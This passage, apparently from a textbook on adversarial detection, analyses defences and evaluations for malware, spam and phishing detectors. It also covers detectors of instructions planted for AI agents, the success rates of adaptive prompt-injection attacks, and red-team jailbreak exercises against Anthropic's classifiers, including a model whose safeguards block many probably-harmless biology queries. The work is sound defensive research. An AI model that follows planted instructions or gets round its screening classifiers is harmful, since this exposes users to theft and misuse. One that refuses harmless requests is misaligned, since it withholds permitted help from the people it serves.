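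Adversarial training can also go wrong if Δ(x) includes changes that no adversary could make. Suppose a certain kind of malicious PDF does its damage by running a script, so it must contain the keyword "/JavaScript". If the simulated adversary may delete this keyword from the feature vector, the detector learns not to rely on it and loses one of its best clues.

Tong and colleagues (2019) called a feature conserved if the adversary cannot change it without breaking the attack. They found that adversarial training on feature vectors did little to protect one type of PDF detector against attacks that modify working files. Training that accounted for conserved features made the detectors significantly more robust.

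A designer can look for conserved features, the ones an attack needs in order to work, by deleting parts of a malicious file and running the rest in a sandbox. The false positives added by relying on these features are likely to be legitimate files that share them, such as PDF forms that use scripts to check what people type. A feature is conserved only for a particular kind of attack, so an adversary who finds a way to do the same damage without a script can drop the keyword that marks one.

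### Training against paraphrases

An adversary can plant instructions, such as an order to send her money, in the web pages and emails that an AI agent reads for a user. She can word the same instruction in countless ways in ordinary language, so a designer cannot rely on particular words appearing. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) built a detector that labels each sentence and deletes the malicious ones before the agent reads the text.

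Whether an instruction is malicious depends on what the user asked for. The detector therefore uses an embedding φ, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. If q is the user's request, s is the document and s_j is one of its sentences, the feature vector joins two lists:

φ(s_j) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without s_j)

The second list measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole.

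Liu and colleagues then trained versions of the detector on a mixture of original and altered attacks:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss on original text + α × loss on altered text

The researchers altered the attacks in two ways. In the first, they shifted the numbers in the feature vector slightly in the direction that most increased the loss, even if no real sentence had such a vector. In the second, they had a language model paraphrase the planted instructions without feedback from the detector.

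The detector was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and personal tasks. The fixed attack always used the same wording, while the adaptive attack's instructions were repeatedly rewritten to get past the defence being tested. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two other models gave similar results.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
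|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0% | 26.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Context-aware detector, without adversarial training | 57.6% | 0% | 8.0% |

Adversarial training could reduce the adaptive attack's success against the context-aware detector to zero, with a modest further loss of completed tasks. The two ways of altering the attacks worked about equally well, though paraphrasing usually let the agent complete slightly more tasks. Liu and colleagues were surprised that such simple paraphrases protected the detector against a much stronger attack. The variety of the paraphrases may be the reason, as it was for the learned attack on Android detectors.

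An agent may fail at a task when the detector deletes an innocent sentence. Even before adversarial training, the detector reduced the share of completed tasks from 65.8% to 57.6%. Adversarial training greatly reduced successful attacks on banking tasks with almost no further loss of completed tasks, but on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub it did little to reduce attacks and prevented the agent from finishing many more tasks.

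### Scores that can only rise

Many attacks only add content, such as innocent words, borrowed code or extra imports. Incer and colleagues (2018) proposed malware detectors that make such attacks useless. The detector's score must be monotone, which means that

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever every feature of x′ is at least as large as in x

A monotone detector that blocks a file also blocks every file that an adversary can make by increasing the file's feature values. This guarantee follows from the definition of monotonicity, so it does not depend on any simulated attack. A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative.

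A drawback of monotone detectors is that they cannot treat added content as evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a backup program and a piece of ransomware both encrypt files, which adds 4 points to their scores, and the backup program also has a help menu, for which an ordinary detector subtracts 3. With a threshold of 2, the ordinary detector blocks the ransomware at 4 points and passes the backup program at 1. But if the ransomware's author adds a help menu, the ransomware also scores 1 and passes. A monotone detector cannot subtract points for the menu, so it must block both programs or neither, unless it has another feature that separates them.

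The guarantee does not cover removals either. If a spammer misspells a telltale word, the word's count falls, and the score may fall with it.

### Even weights, ensembles and randomisation

When a detector relies heavily on a few features, the adversary needs to change only those. Suppose a spam message has six features with weights of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the filter blocks scores above 4. Removing the first feature and any one of the others lowers the score from 10 to 4, and the message passes. If all six features had equal weights with the same total, each weight would be about 1.7 and the spammer would have to remove four features.

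SecSVM spreads its weights more evenly than an ordinary linear detector. In McFadden and colleagues' tests with matched surrogates and up to 20 queries, random additions of code evaded the ordinary detector 74% of the time and SecSVM 54% of the time. The learned attack evaded the ordinary detector 99% of the time and SecSVM 98% of the time, so the more even weights made almost no difference against it. Before any attack, SecSVM's F-measure was 0.787, compared with 0.817 for the ordinary detector.

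Another way to spread the weights is to combine several detectors trained on different samples of the data or different subsets of the features. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) reviews work by Biggio and colleagues which found that both kinds of ensemble make evasion harder. Training on subsets of features helps most when a few features dominate. In the matched tests, the greedy attack evaded a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, 66% of the time, compared with 99% for the linear detector. But the learned attack evaded the forest 93% of the time, so much of the forest's apparent advantage came from the weakness of the greedy attack.

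Defenders use randomisation to make a detector harder to study. Sethi and colleagues describe a scheme that divides the features among several detectors and picks one at random for each input. They also mention filters that give the correct answer only 80% of the time. Such a filter misses a fifth of the malicious inputs it would otherwise catch and flags a fifth of the legitimate inputs it would otherwise pass. An adversary who sends the same blocked message ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. Choosing among five detectors has the same weakness if a message evades just one of them and the operator picks again each time the message is sent.

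Sethi and colleagues object that all these defences make successful attacks harder to recover from. If a detector accepts only inputs that closely resemble legitimate ones, an adversary who gets past it has learned to imitate them closely, so her inputs are hard to notice and hard to separate from legitimate ones when the operator retrains. They propose using a simpler detector that hides the importance of some features. It is easier to evade, but successful attacks should stand out more. This proposal conflicts with Li and Vorobeychik's finding that detectors need more features when they face an adversary. Which design misses fewer attacks over time probably depends on how quickly the operator can recognise an attack and retrain.

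### A second detector for unfamiliar files

Some malware classifiers work alongside a drift detector, which refers the files least like the training data to an analyst. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) simulated an adversary who had to get past both the classifier and the detector.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the adversary knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build surrogate classifiers. She could raise feature values but not lower them, so a monotone classifier would have been immune to her changes, but the classifier tested was an ordinary neural network. On a set of Windows files, she could alter only 17 of the 2,381 features, which were scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier alone missed 78% of the malware when the size of her change was limited to 0.25, and 98% when the limit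 was 0.5. On Android apps, it missed 98% when she could add 200 features.

To evade the drift detector as well, a file had to stay out of the 500 strangest that the analyst examined. One drift detector, CADE, compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and measures the file's distance d from the centre of each class. If m is the median distance for training files of that class and b is a constant, the file's anomaly score is

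|d − m| / (b × m)

CADE uses the lower of a file's scores for the two classes. A large change could get a file past the classifier but move it so far from the legitimate centre that CADE flagged it. As a result, the adversary's success against the classifier and CADE together sometimes fell as she made larger changes. The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. It treats a file far on the legitimate side as typical, even if the file is unusual in other ways, so large changes aimed at the classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

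This defence takes analysts' time. In the Android test set, 406 of the 4,103 apps were malicious, so at least 94 of the 500 apps the analyst examined must have been legitimate.

### Watching for a series of queries

A detector that judges each input separately cannot recognise an adversary testing one version after another. A query monitor stores recent inputs and checks for series of near-copies or accounts with many blocked inputs. It has to recognise the attack before a version gets past the detector. The monitor for image classifiers described earlier needed 20 to 45 queries on average to do this. McFadden and colleagues' attack on Android detectors needed an average of 3.6 queries with a matched surrogate, so a monitor that slow would usually react too late.

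A monitor that acts faster also suspends more legitimate users. Suppose an operator suspends any account that has three blocked inputs in one day. If the detector has a false positive rate of 1%, a legitimate user who submits 50 inputs that day has about a 1.4% chance of suspension. Among a million such users, about 14,000 would be suspended every day. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, only two or three would be. These figures assume that false positives occur at random. In practice, the detector is likely to flag the same people repeatedly, such as security researchers who handle malware samples.

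### Why defences fail when others retest them

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences for image classifiers that had recently appeared at leading machine learning conferences. Adaptive attacks were already the standard way to test such defences, and the designers of these thirteen had tried them, but their tests were incomplete. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a tester must tailor the attack to each defence by hand.

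Testing a defence only with attacks that ignore it can make the defence look far better than it is. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Against McFadden and colleagues' hardened detectors, an attack trained once and then kept fixed succeeded only 0.1% of the time, while attacks trained against those detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. The two success rates come from different periods, but adaptation probably explains most of the gap. Dalvi and colleagues' test of their adversary-aware naive Bayes filter was similarly limited, because it used only the adversary the filter was designed for.

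A defence with a mathematical proof can still fail if an attacker makes changes that the proof does not cover. Some image classifiers come with a certificate that no change up to a certain size can alter the label. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that makes changes larger than the certified size but still invisible to people. The classifier then gives the wrong label and issues a certificate for it.

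A tester can sometimes recognise a weak attack from its results. An adversary with more options should never do worse, because she can ignore the new ones, so for the strongest attack a security evaluation curve never rises. When Yang and colleagues allowed the adversary larger changes, her success against CADE sometimes fell, which shows that their attack was not the strongest possible. Likewise, in Liu and colleagues' tests, the fixed attack succeeded against the undefended agent more often than the adaptive attack did, although an adaptive adversary could have reused the fixed wording. The 8.0% success rate against the context-aware detector may therefore also be too low.

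A sound test assumes an adversary who knows the defence and attacks the whole system, including any drift detector or query monitor. The tester should also run simple attacks, such as random changes, judge the defence by the attack that works best against it, and report the false positive rate.

### Classifiers that screen requests to AI models

AI companies face the same problem when they try to stop people from using their models to build weapons. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to give help it is supposed to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. A false negative here is a harmful exchange the detectors miss, and a false positive is a harmless request they refuse.

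The designers begin with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers of each kind, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them to vary the training data. One classifier screens each request and another screens the answer. The second updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through.

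Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained answers to more than six.

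The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. It cut the success rate of a fixed set of artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. However, the people in the paid exercise had attacked the prototype, not the improved version with its low rate of wrong refusals.

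*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares its own version of the 2025 design with three successors, all of which judge each answer together with the request. The final design first uses a probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity and needs very little compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, forming an ensemble whose members use different evidence. On a set of earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and the larger classifier were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination missed fewer attacks than either classifier alone.

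In the table, an attack counts as a vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts by paid attackers | Vulnerabilities found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
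| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates include correct refusals, so the final design wrongly refused at most 1 in 2,000 ordinary queries. It added only 3.5% as much computation as the 2025 design did.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. If that design had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models also differed, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

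The balance between the two errors is different again for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, so it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company at first blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 and sent them to a less capable model. A rewritten classifier later cut these diversions by about 85%. The company says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it does not report what share it misses.

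Outside testers also encountered the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about their results, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

### What a passed test establishes

When a defence passes a test, this shows that particular people, with a certain amount of knowledge, time and pay, failed to break one version of it. The result can depend heavily on when the test ends. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test in which 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so the system would have passed if the test had ended after five days.

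Results also depend on who takes part. In the paid exercise, nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the system with two classifiers in sequence. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the exercise did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Some tests are harder on a defence than real use would be. In the public test, participants could see from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real adversary might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the test, whereas in normal use it could retrain them and investigate users who repeatedly set them off.

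Many failed attempts can put an upper limit on the success rate of similar attempts. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit does not apply to a new kind of attack or to an adversary who learns from her failures.

A test can also indicate how much effort an evasion takes. The paid attackers found only one vulnerability in the final design, which took 30 hours to discover. That effort may deter someone who would gain little from evasion, but not an adversary who would gain a lot or who can get a working method from somebody else.

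Finally, a result may not hold after the operator updates the detector. When McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened Android detectors every month with newly labelled apps, the average success rate of the fixed attack rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, and the detectors performed almost as well on unaltered apps as they did with ordinary updates.

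## Observation of detectors in use

In most of the tests described so far, researchers simulated an adversary or recruited people to act as one. Real adversaries choose their own methods and rarely explain them, so researchers have to infer those methods from the inputs adversaries leave behind.

### How phishers alter their pages

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had difficulty classifying. The detector works on images of the pages. Separate classifiers identify the logo, compare the page's appearance with that of known sites and look for input forms. The system combines their results into a score, then automatically blocks or allows the page, or refers it to analysts if the score is unclear.

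The researchers limited the study to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and referred 9,174 to analysts. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of 4,600 referred pages before they had found 100 that somebody might have altered to confuse a classifier. They then independently identified the tricks on each of the 100 pages and met to settle disagreements.

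| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms, or a grid of forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking prevent software from reading the company's name in the image, and phishers have used them for decades. None of the tricks requires knowledge of the detector's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that phishers rely on methods that take little effort and are unlikely to come from gradient calculations.

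The way they chose the pages biases the sample towards that conclusion. It contains only pages that the system had referred to analysts, which excludes any page the system scored as clearly legitimate. Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack keeps lowering the score well past the threshold, so its most successful results would have been missing from the 9,174. A subtle change to the pixels might also be invisible in a screenshot. The detector handled the 100 pages poorly, but because it had referred them to analysts, they cannot all be counted as confirmed false negatives. Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how many it would have let through.

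The sample also cannot show how common evasion is, because nobody examined the hundreds of thousands of pages that the system classified by itself. The 100 pages are about 2% of the referred pages that the researchers looked at.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that some of the 100 pages came from a gradient attack. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* provides the screenshots, so others can check the classification.

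The better argument is that observing the detector may not be worth a phisher's time and money. To see how it treats her page, she would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. She has little reason to do this if cropping a logo is enough to avoid detection. This argument is convincing for mass phishing, but less so for an adversary with one very valuable target.

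A larger study avoids part of the selection problem. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested published detectors on 451,000 real phishing sites, so a page that a detector confidently passed counted as a miss. Some detectors that had been very accurate on curated collections did much worse on these sites. The researchers analysed 6,000 failures by hand and found that simple tricks were again among the main causes. Removing the logo was enough to defeat detectors that identify a page by its logo. But phishers also imitated harmless logos and exploited weaknesses in how the detectors process a page.

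*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradient-based attacks. This absence is weak evidence that nobody uses them, because investigators have no reliable way to tell a gradient-based attack from one based on a good guess.

### Several layers of defence

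A spammer on Facebook has to get past much more than one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner Meta, describe four layers that examine an action such as posting an image:

- **Automation:** is a script or bot performing the action?
- **Access:** is the account fake or stolen?
- **Activity:** does the account behave like a spammer's, for example by posting unusually fast?
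- **Application:** does the content itself break the rules?

The content classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. A blocked spammer does not learn which layer caught her. The system may ban her, remove the post, show her a CAPTCHA or wait before acting, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This undermines the query attacks described earlier, which need a prompt and consistent answer to each query. The automation layer also blocks rapid queries.

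Suppose a spammer finds a wording that gets past the content classifier 90% of the time, while each of the three other layers lets through 20% of her posts. If the layers err independently, 0.9 × 0.2³, or about 0.7%, of her posts get past all four. A test of the content classifier alone would show a false negative rate of 90%.

The designers accept that the system will miss some spam. Each spam post earns very little, so professional spammers must post a lot, which makes them conspicuous. Somebody who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user may get past the activity layer, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few such attacks because they take so much effort. Their account describes how the system works but gives no detection rates.

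Researchers seldom test attacks or defences on real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers about attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on a real system, and 27% did not mention economics.

### Effort in two contests

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code without changing how the pages looked. A page scored a point for each of seven detectors that gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Contestants could see these probabilities, and the number of queries broke ties. Four teams scored all 70 points.

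| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners were nearly twice as efficient in their use of queries as the third-place team. But the third-place team was one person who finished in 12 days, whereas the winners were two people who took until the last day of the contest. The third-place entrant therefore spent at most 12 person-days and the winners at most 84, although nobody recorded the hours they worked. The fourth team probably automated its attack, which takes many queries but little labour.

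The scoring influenced the methods. The winners said they had first considered training a copy of the detectors, but changed their minds when they saw how few queries the leader had used. A phisher isn't ranked by query count and has no reason to limit her queries except their cost, so she might well prefer the fourth team's approach.

Simple methods also won a malware contest in 2020. Defenders submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%. Attackers then altered 50 malicious Windows programs, which still had to work. The winning detector, by Quiring and colleagues, included a defence against repeated queries and stopped 77% of the altered programs. Yet the winning attackers, Ceschin and colleagues, got all 50 of theirs past every detector, mainly by embedding each one inside another program.

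### Spam as a changing stream

Data from a single month cannot show whether a trick is becoming more or less common. Spam is the easiest malicious input to follow over many years, because anyone can collect it by publishing an email address and waiting.

In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), Fawcett urged researchers to study spam as a stream that changes over time. Its volume alone varies greatly. One archive received an average of 146 spam messages a week in 2002, with a standard deviation of 55. Fawcett combined these figures with his own legitimate mail and estimated that spam's weekly share ranged from 67% to 99%. In another person's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. A change in volume alters how many spam messages a filter misses, but not necessarily its false negative rate. A filter that misses 5% of spam lets through 5 of 100 spam messages and 10 of 200.

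Spam topics change too. Fawcett tested which words became unusually frequent in particular weeks of 2002. "Nigeria" and "lagos" surged together in week 18, during a wave of money-transfer scams, and "christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003, spammers began advertising playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men. A filter trained in March would have had no examples of this campaign and might have missed it, even if the spammers had not disguised it.

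Other changes are clearly deliberate. Spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put HTML comments inside words, where a filter would read them but the recipient would not see them. An HTML comment inside a word has no use except to fool a filter, so it is much better evidence of evasion than a new topic.

### Which spam tricks died out

In 2006, Pu and Webb used SpamAssassin's rules to track individual spammer tricks through a public spam archive. For each rule, they measured the share of each month's spam that matched it. They called a trick extinct if its share fell to zero or nearly zero, and co-existing if it persisted to the end of the study even though filters could detect it. The other tricks had complex histories. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007.

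| History of the rule | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Co-existing | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

About half of the rules went extinct in each study, but the two results are only loosely comparable. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria for extinction, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, and their extinct group includes rules that matched almost nothing throughout the study. Irwin and Friedman also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which had kept only about half of the rules from the version Pu and Webb used.

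A rule can stop matching spam even though spammers still use the trick it was written to catch. For example, one SpamAssassin rule matches four misspellings of "Viagra", so it would stop matching if spammers switched to a fifth.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues examined whether spammers were reacting to filters. They compared six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, using only the rules that examine a message's content.

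For every release except the newest, spam matched fewer of the newly added rules after the release date. Over 65% of the spam from 2006 matched more rules in the January 2007 release than in any other, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007 did. Some old tricks remained in use. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for only 60% of spam, perhaps because some spammers were still using old mailing software.

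Spammers' use of HTML to break up words rose in 2003 and then slowly declined. Their use of illegal characters in subject lines dipped after SpamAssassin began detecting them in 2003, but then rose again and did not fall until after 2008. A trick that filters recognise can still help spammers if the message's total score stays below the threshold.

Calais Guerra and colleagues interpret the general decline as spammers abandoning tricks that filters had learned to detect. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear without any reaction from spammers. Developers write rules for tricks that are already common, and a trick is especially likely to get a rule when its use peaks. If tricks fall out of use anyway, matches will fall after each release. The use of HTML to break up words began to decline at the end of 2003, about half a year before SpamAssassin released rules against it in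 June 2004. SpamAssassin therefore cannot have started that decline, though other filters may have detected the trick earlier.

The study also counts matching rules rather than false negatives. A message that matches fewer of the new rules may still score above the threshold.

### Malware tests in order of time

Malware researchers usually hold one detector fixed and test it on newer and newer programs. *TESSERACT* (2019), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, sets three conditions for a fair test:

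- Every training program is older than every test program.
- The legitimate and malicious programs in each test period date from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test is realistic.

The malicious and legitimate apps must come from matching periods. If the malicious apps date from 2016 and the legitimate ones from 2013, a detector can separate them by recognising features of newer Android versions rather than signs of malice. Pendlebury and colleagues argued that published F-measures of up to 0.99 for Android detectors were commonly inflated because researchers had broken conditions like this one.

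They summarise a detector's performance over N periods by the area under its curve:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the F-measure, or another measure of performance, in period k. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three periods has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 in every period has the same AUT, but most operators would prefer it after the third period.

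Later studies, including the Android competition of 2025 and the monthly retraining experiments of McFadden and colleagues in 2026, have also trained detectors on older samples and tested them on newer ones. These tests measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated but do not show why, because newer malware combines changes made to evade other detectors with changes unrelated to evasion.

### Separating evasion from ordinary change

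Suppose a detector misses 5% of malicious inputs when it is new and 20% a year later. This could happen because adversaries now disguise a fifth of their inputs and the detector misses 80% of these, since 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. It could also happen because a fifth of the inputs now belong to a new kind of scam, which the detector misses equally often even though nobody designed it to evade detection. The difference matters because only adversaries who are evading the detector will respond when the operator retrains it.

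Judging by the phishing logs, ordinary change can cause more detector failures than evasion. About 4,500 of the 4,600 pages that the researchers examined were simply unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. In a poster, Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to such "natural" changes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* found that detectors with fixed lists of logos fall behind when companies redesign their sites. But a screenshot does not show whether a phisher used a new logo because it is on the real site or because she noticed that it gets past the detector.

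Dated records would help distinguish evasion from ordinary change. If a spammer rewrites her messages within days of each filter update, and changes exactly the features that the update began to measure, she is probably reacting to the updates. A rise in false positives suggests ordinary change, because evasion doesn't alter legitimate inputs. However, some ordinary changes, such as a new scam, may affect only malicious inputs and so not raise false positives.

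An operator could also train two detectors on the same data but with different features, then use one to block inputs and run the other silently. Suppose both catch 95% of malicious inputs at first, but a year later the active detector catches 70% and the silent one 85%. If ordinary change affects both equally, it accounts for a loss of about 10 percentage points, and the active detector's additional 15-point loss suggests that adversaries reacted to it. That estimate may be too low, because some disguises aimed at the active detector will also fool the silent one. The operator would still need another way to find malicious inputs that both detectors miss.

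### A browser that catches 14% of phishing pages

Published detection rates for systems in use need the same care. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) states that Google's in-browser phishing detector catches only 14% of real-world threats. It cites *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024), which studied the classifier built into Chrome versions released between 2019 and 2023.

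Pourmohamad and colleagues tested the classifier on pages from PhishTank, a public site where volunteers report suspected phishing and vote on it. The 14% is the share of these reported pages that this one component caught. The version tested was at least three years old by 2026. Chrome also checks addresses against Google's blocklist, so it may have blocked some of the other 86%.

Some of the misses result from how the classifier works. It runs on the user's device, so it has to be small and fast. It consistently failed to block phishing pages that had no login form. Pourmohamad and colleagues also confirmed that a phisher could bypass it by adding a very large number of elements to a page. Other misses are likely due to a threshold set to limit false warnings. Chrome has about three billion users, so if each of them opened one legitimate page and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000,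 it would show 30,000 false warnings.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh ran their own detector on a live feed of web addresses from September 2023 to January 2024, and it flagged 25,796 pages as phishing. They checked 2,500 of these by hand and confirmed 2,388, or about 96%. The detection rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many phishing pages the detector missed.

The same gap affects the count of evasive pages. Of the 2,388 confirmed pages, 765 (32%) used techniques such as invisible frames or scripts that delay the login form. If the detector caught 95% of ordinary phishing pages but only half of the evasive ones, the sample would have come from about 1,708 ordinary pages and 1,530 evasive ones, and the true share of evasive pages would be 47%.

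### False negatives that nobody finds

An operator can count a false negative only when something other than the detector identifies the input as malicious. For example, a user may report a phishing page, another detector may flag it, or an investigator may trace a theft back to it. The count is therefore most likely to omit inputs that users, other detectors and investigators also miss, which may include the most effective evasions.

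Reporting delays also hide false negatives. If a phishing page is online for three hours and is first reported after four, a researcher who tests the address will find nothing to classify. PhishTank's collection therefore probably underrepresents short-lived pages and pages aimed at only a few victims.

Checking a random sample of the inputs that passed would solve the problem in principle, but malicious inputs are usually too rare. The scanner in the first section passed 989,110 files, of which 100 were malicious. An analyst would have to examine nearly 100,000 files to find ten false negatives, and might not recognise them all.

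Comparing two detectors takes less work. Suppose detector A catches 800 malicious pages and detector B catches 600, including 480 that A also caught. B has then caught 60% of A's pages. If the two detectors err independently, B has also caught 60% of all malicious pages, so there are 600/0.6, or 1,000, in total. Together the detectors have caught 920, so about 80 have escaped both. But evasion often works on more than one detector. If another 500 pages use a trick that evades both A and B, the counts don't change, so the estimate is still 80 when the true number is 580.

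Researchers can avoid this problem by making the malicious inputs themselves, because they then know how many there are. *PhishTime* describes a system that finds phishing sites that blocklists have missed and copies their main features onto test sites under the researchers' control. Pourmohamad and colleagues also used test sites. In April 2023, Google's blocklist included 10% of their undisguised sites within an hour and 51% after seven days. It missed most of the sites that used cloaking, which shows security scanners a harmless page. Such tests can measure false negatives that no user would have reported, but only for tricks the researchers already know.

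## Incident reports and surveys of practitioners

Operators who discover a false negative have little reason to announce it, so most public accounts come from researchers and security companies. MITRE, a US non-profit, collects such accounts in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS separates "exercises", in which researchers test a system, from "incidents", in which somebody else attacks it.

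### Researchers who got past commercial detectors

In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, studied Cylance PROTECT, an antimalware product built on machine learning. They found that adding certain harmless text to a malicious file could change the file's score enough for the product to pass it. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The same text worked on many different files, so an adversary who learned of it could evade the detector without studying how the detector worked.

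CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that even unsophisticated attackers could use the weakness. Cylance issued a patch, which products that had connected to its service since 21 July 2019 should have received automatically, but CERT/CC said it was unclear whether the patch would stop similar methods. The patch is good evidence that the weakness was real, because the company had no incentive to confirm it. But PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists the case as an exercise. The figures describe files that researchers altered, so they don't measure how many criminals did the same.

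In another case from 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security carried out a surrogate attack on a deployed product, Proofpoint's email protection system, which wrote scores into email headers. They collected these scores, trained a surrogate on them and used it to learn what the system scored favourably. Scores help an adversary much more than labels do, because a score with 1,000 possible values can give her almost ten bits per message, while a binary label gives at most one.

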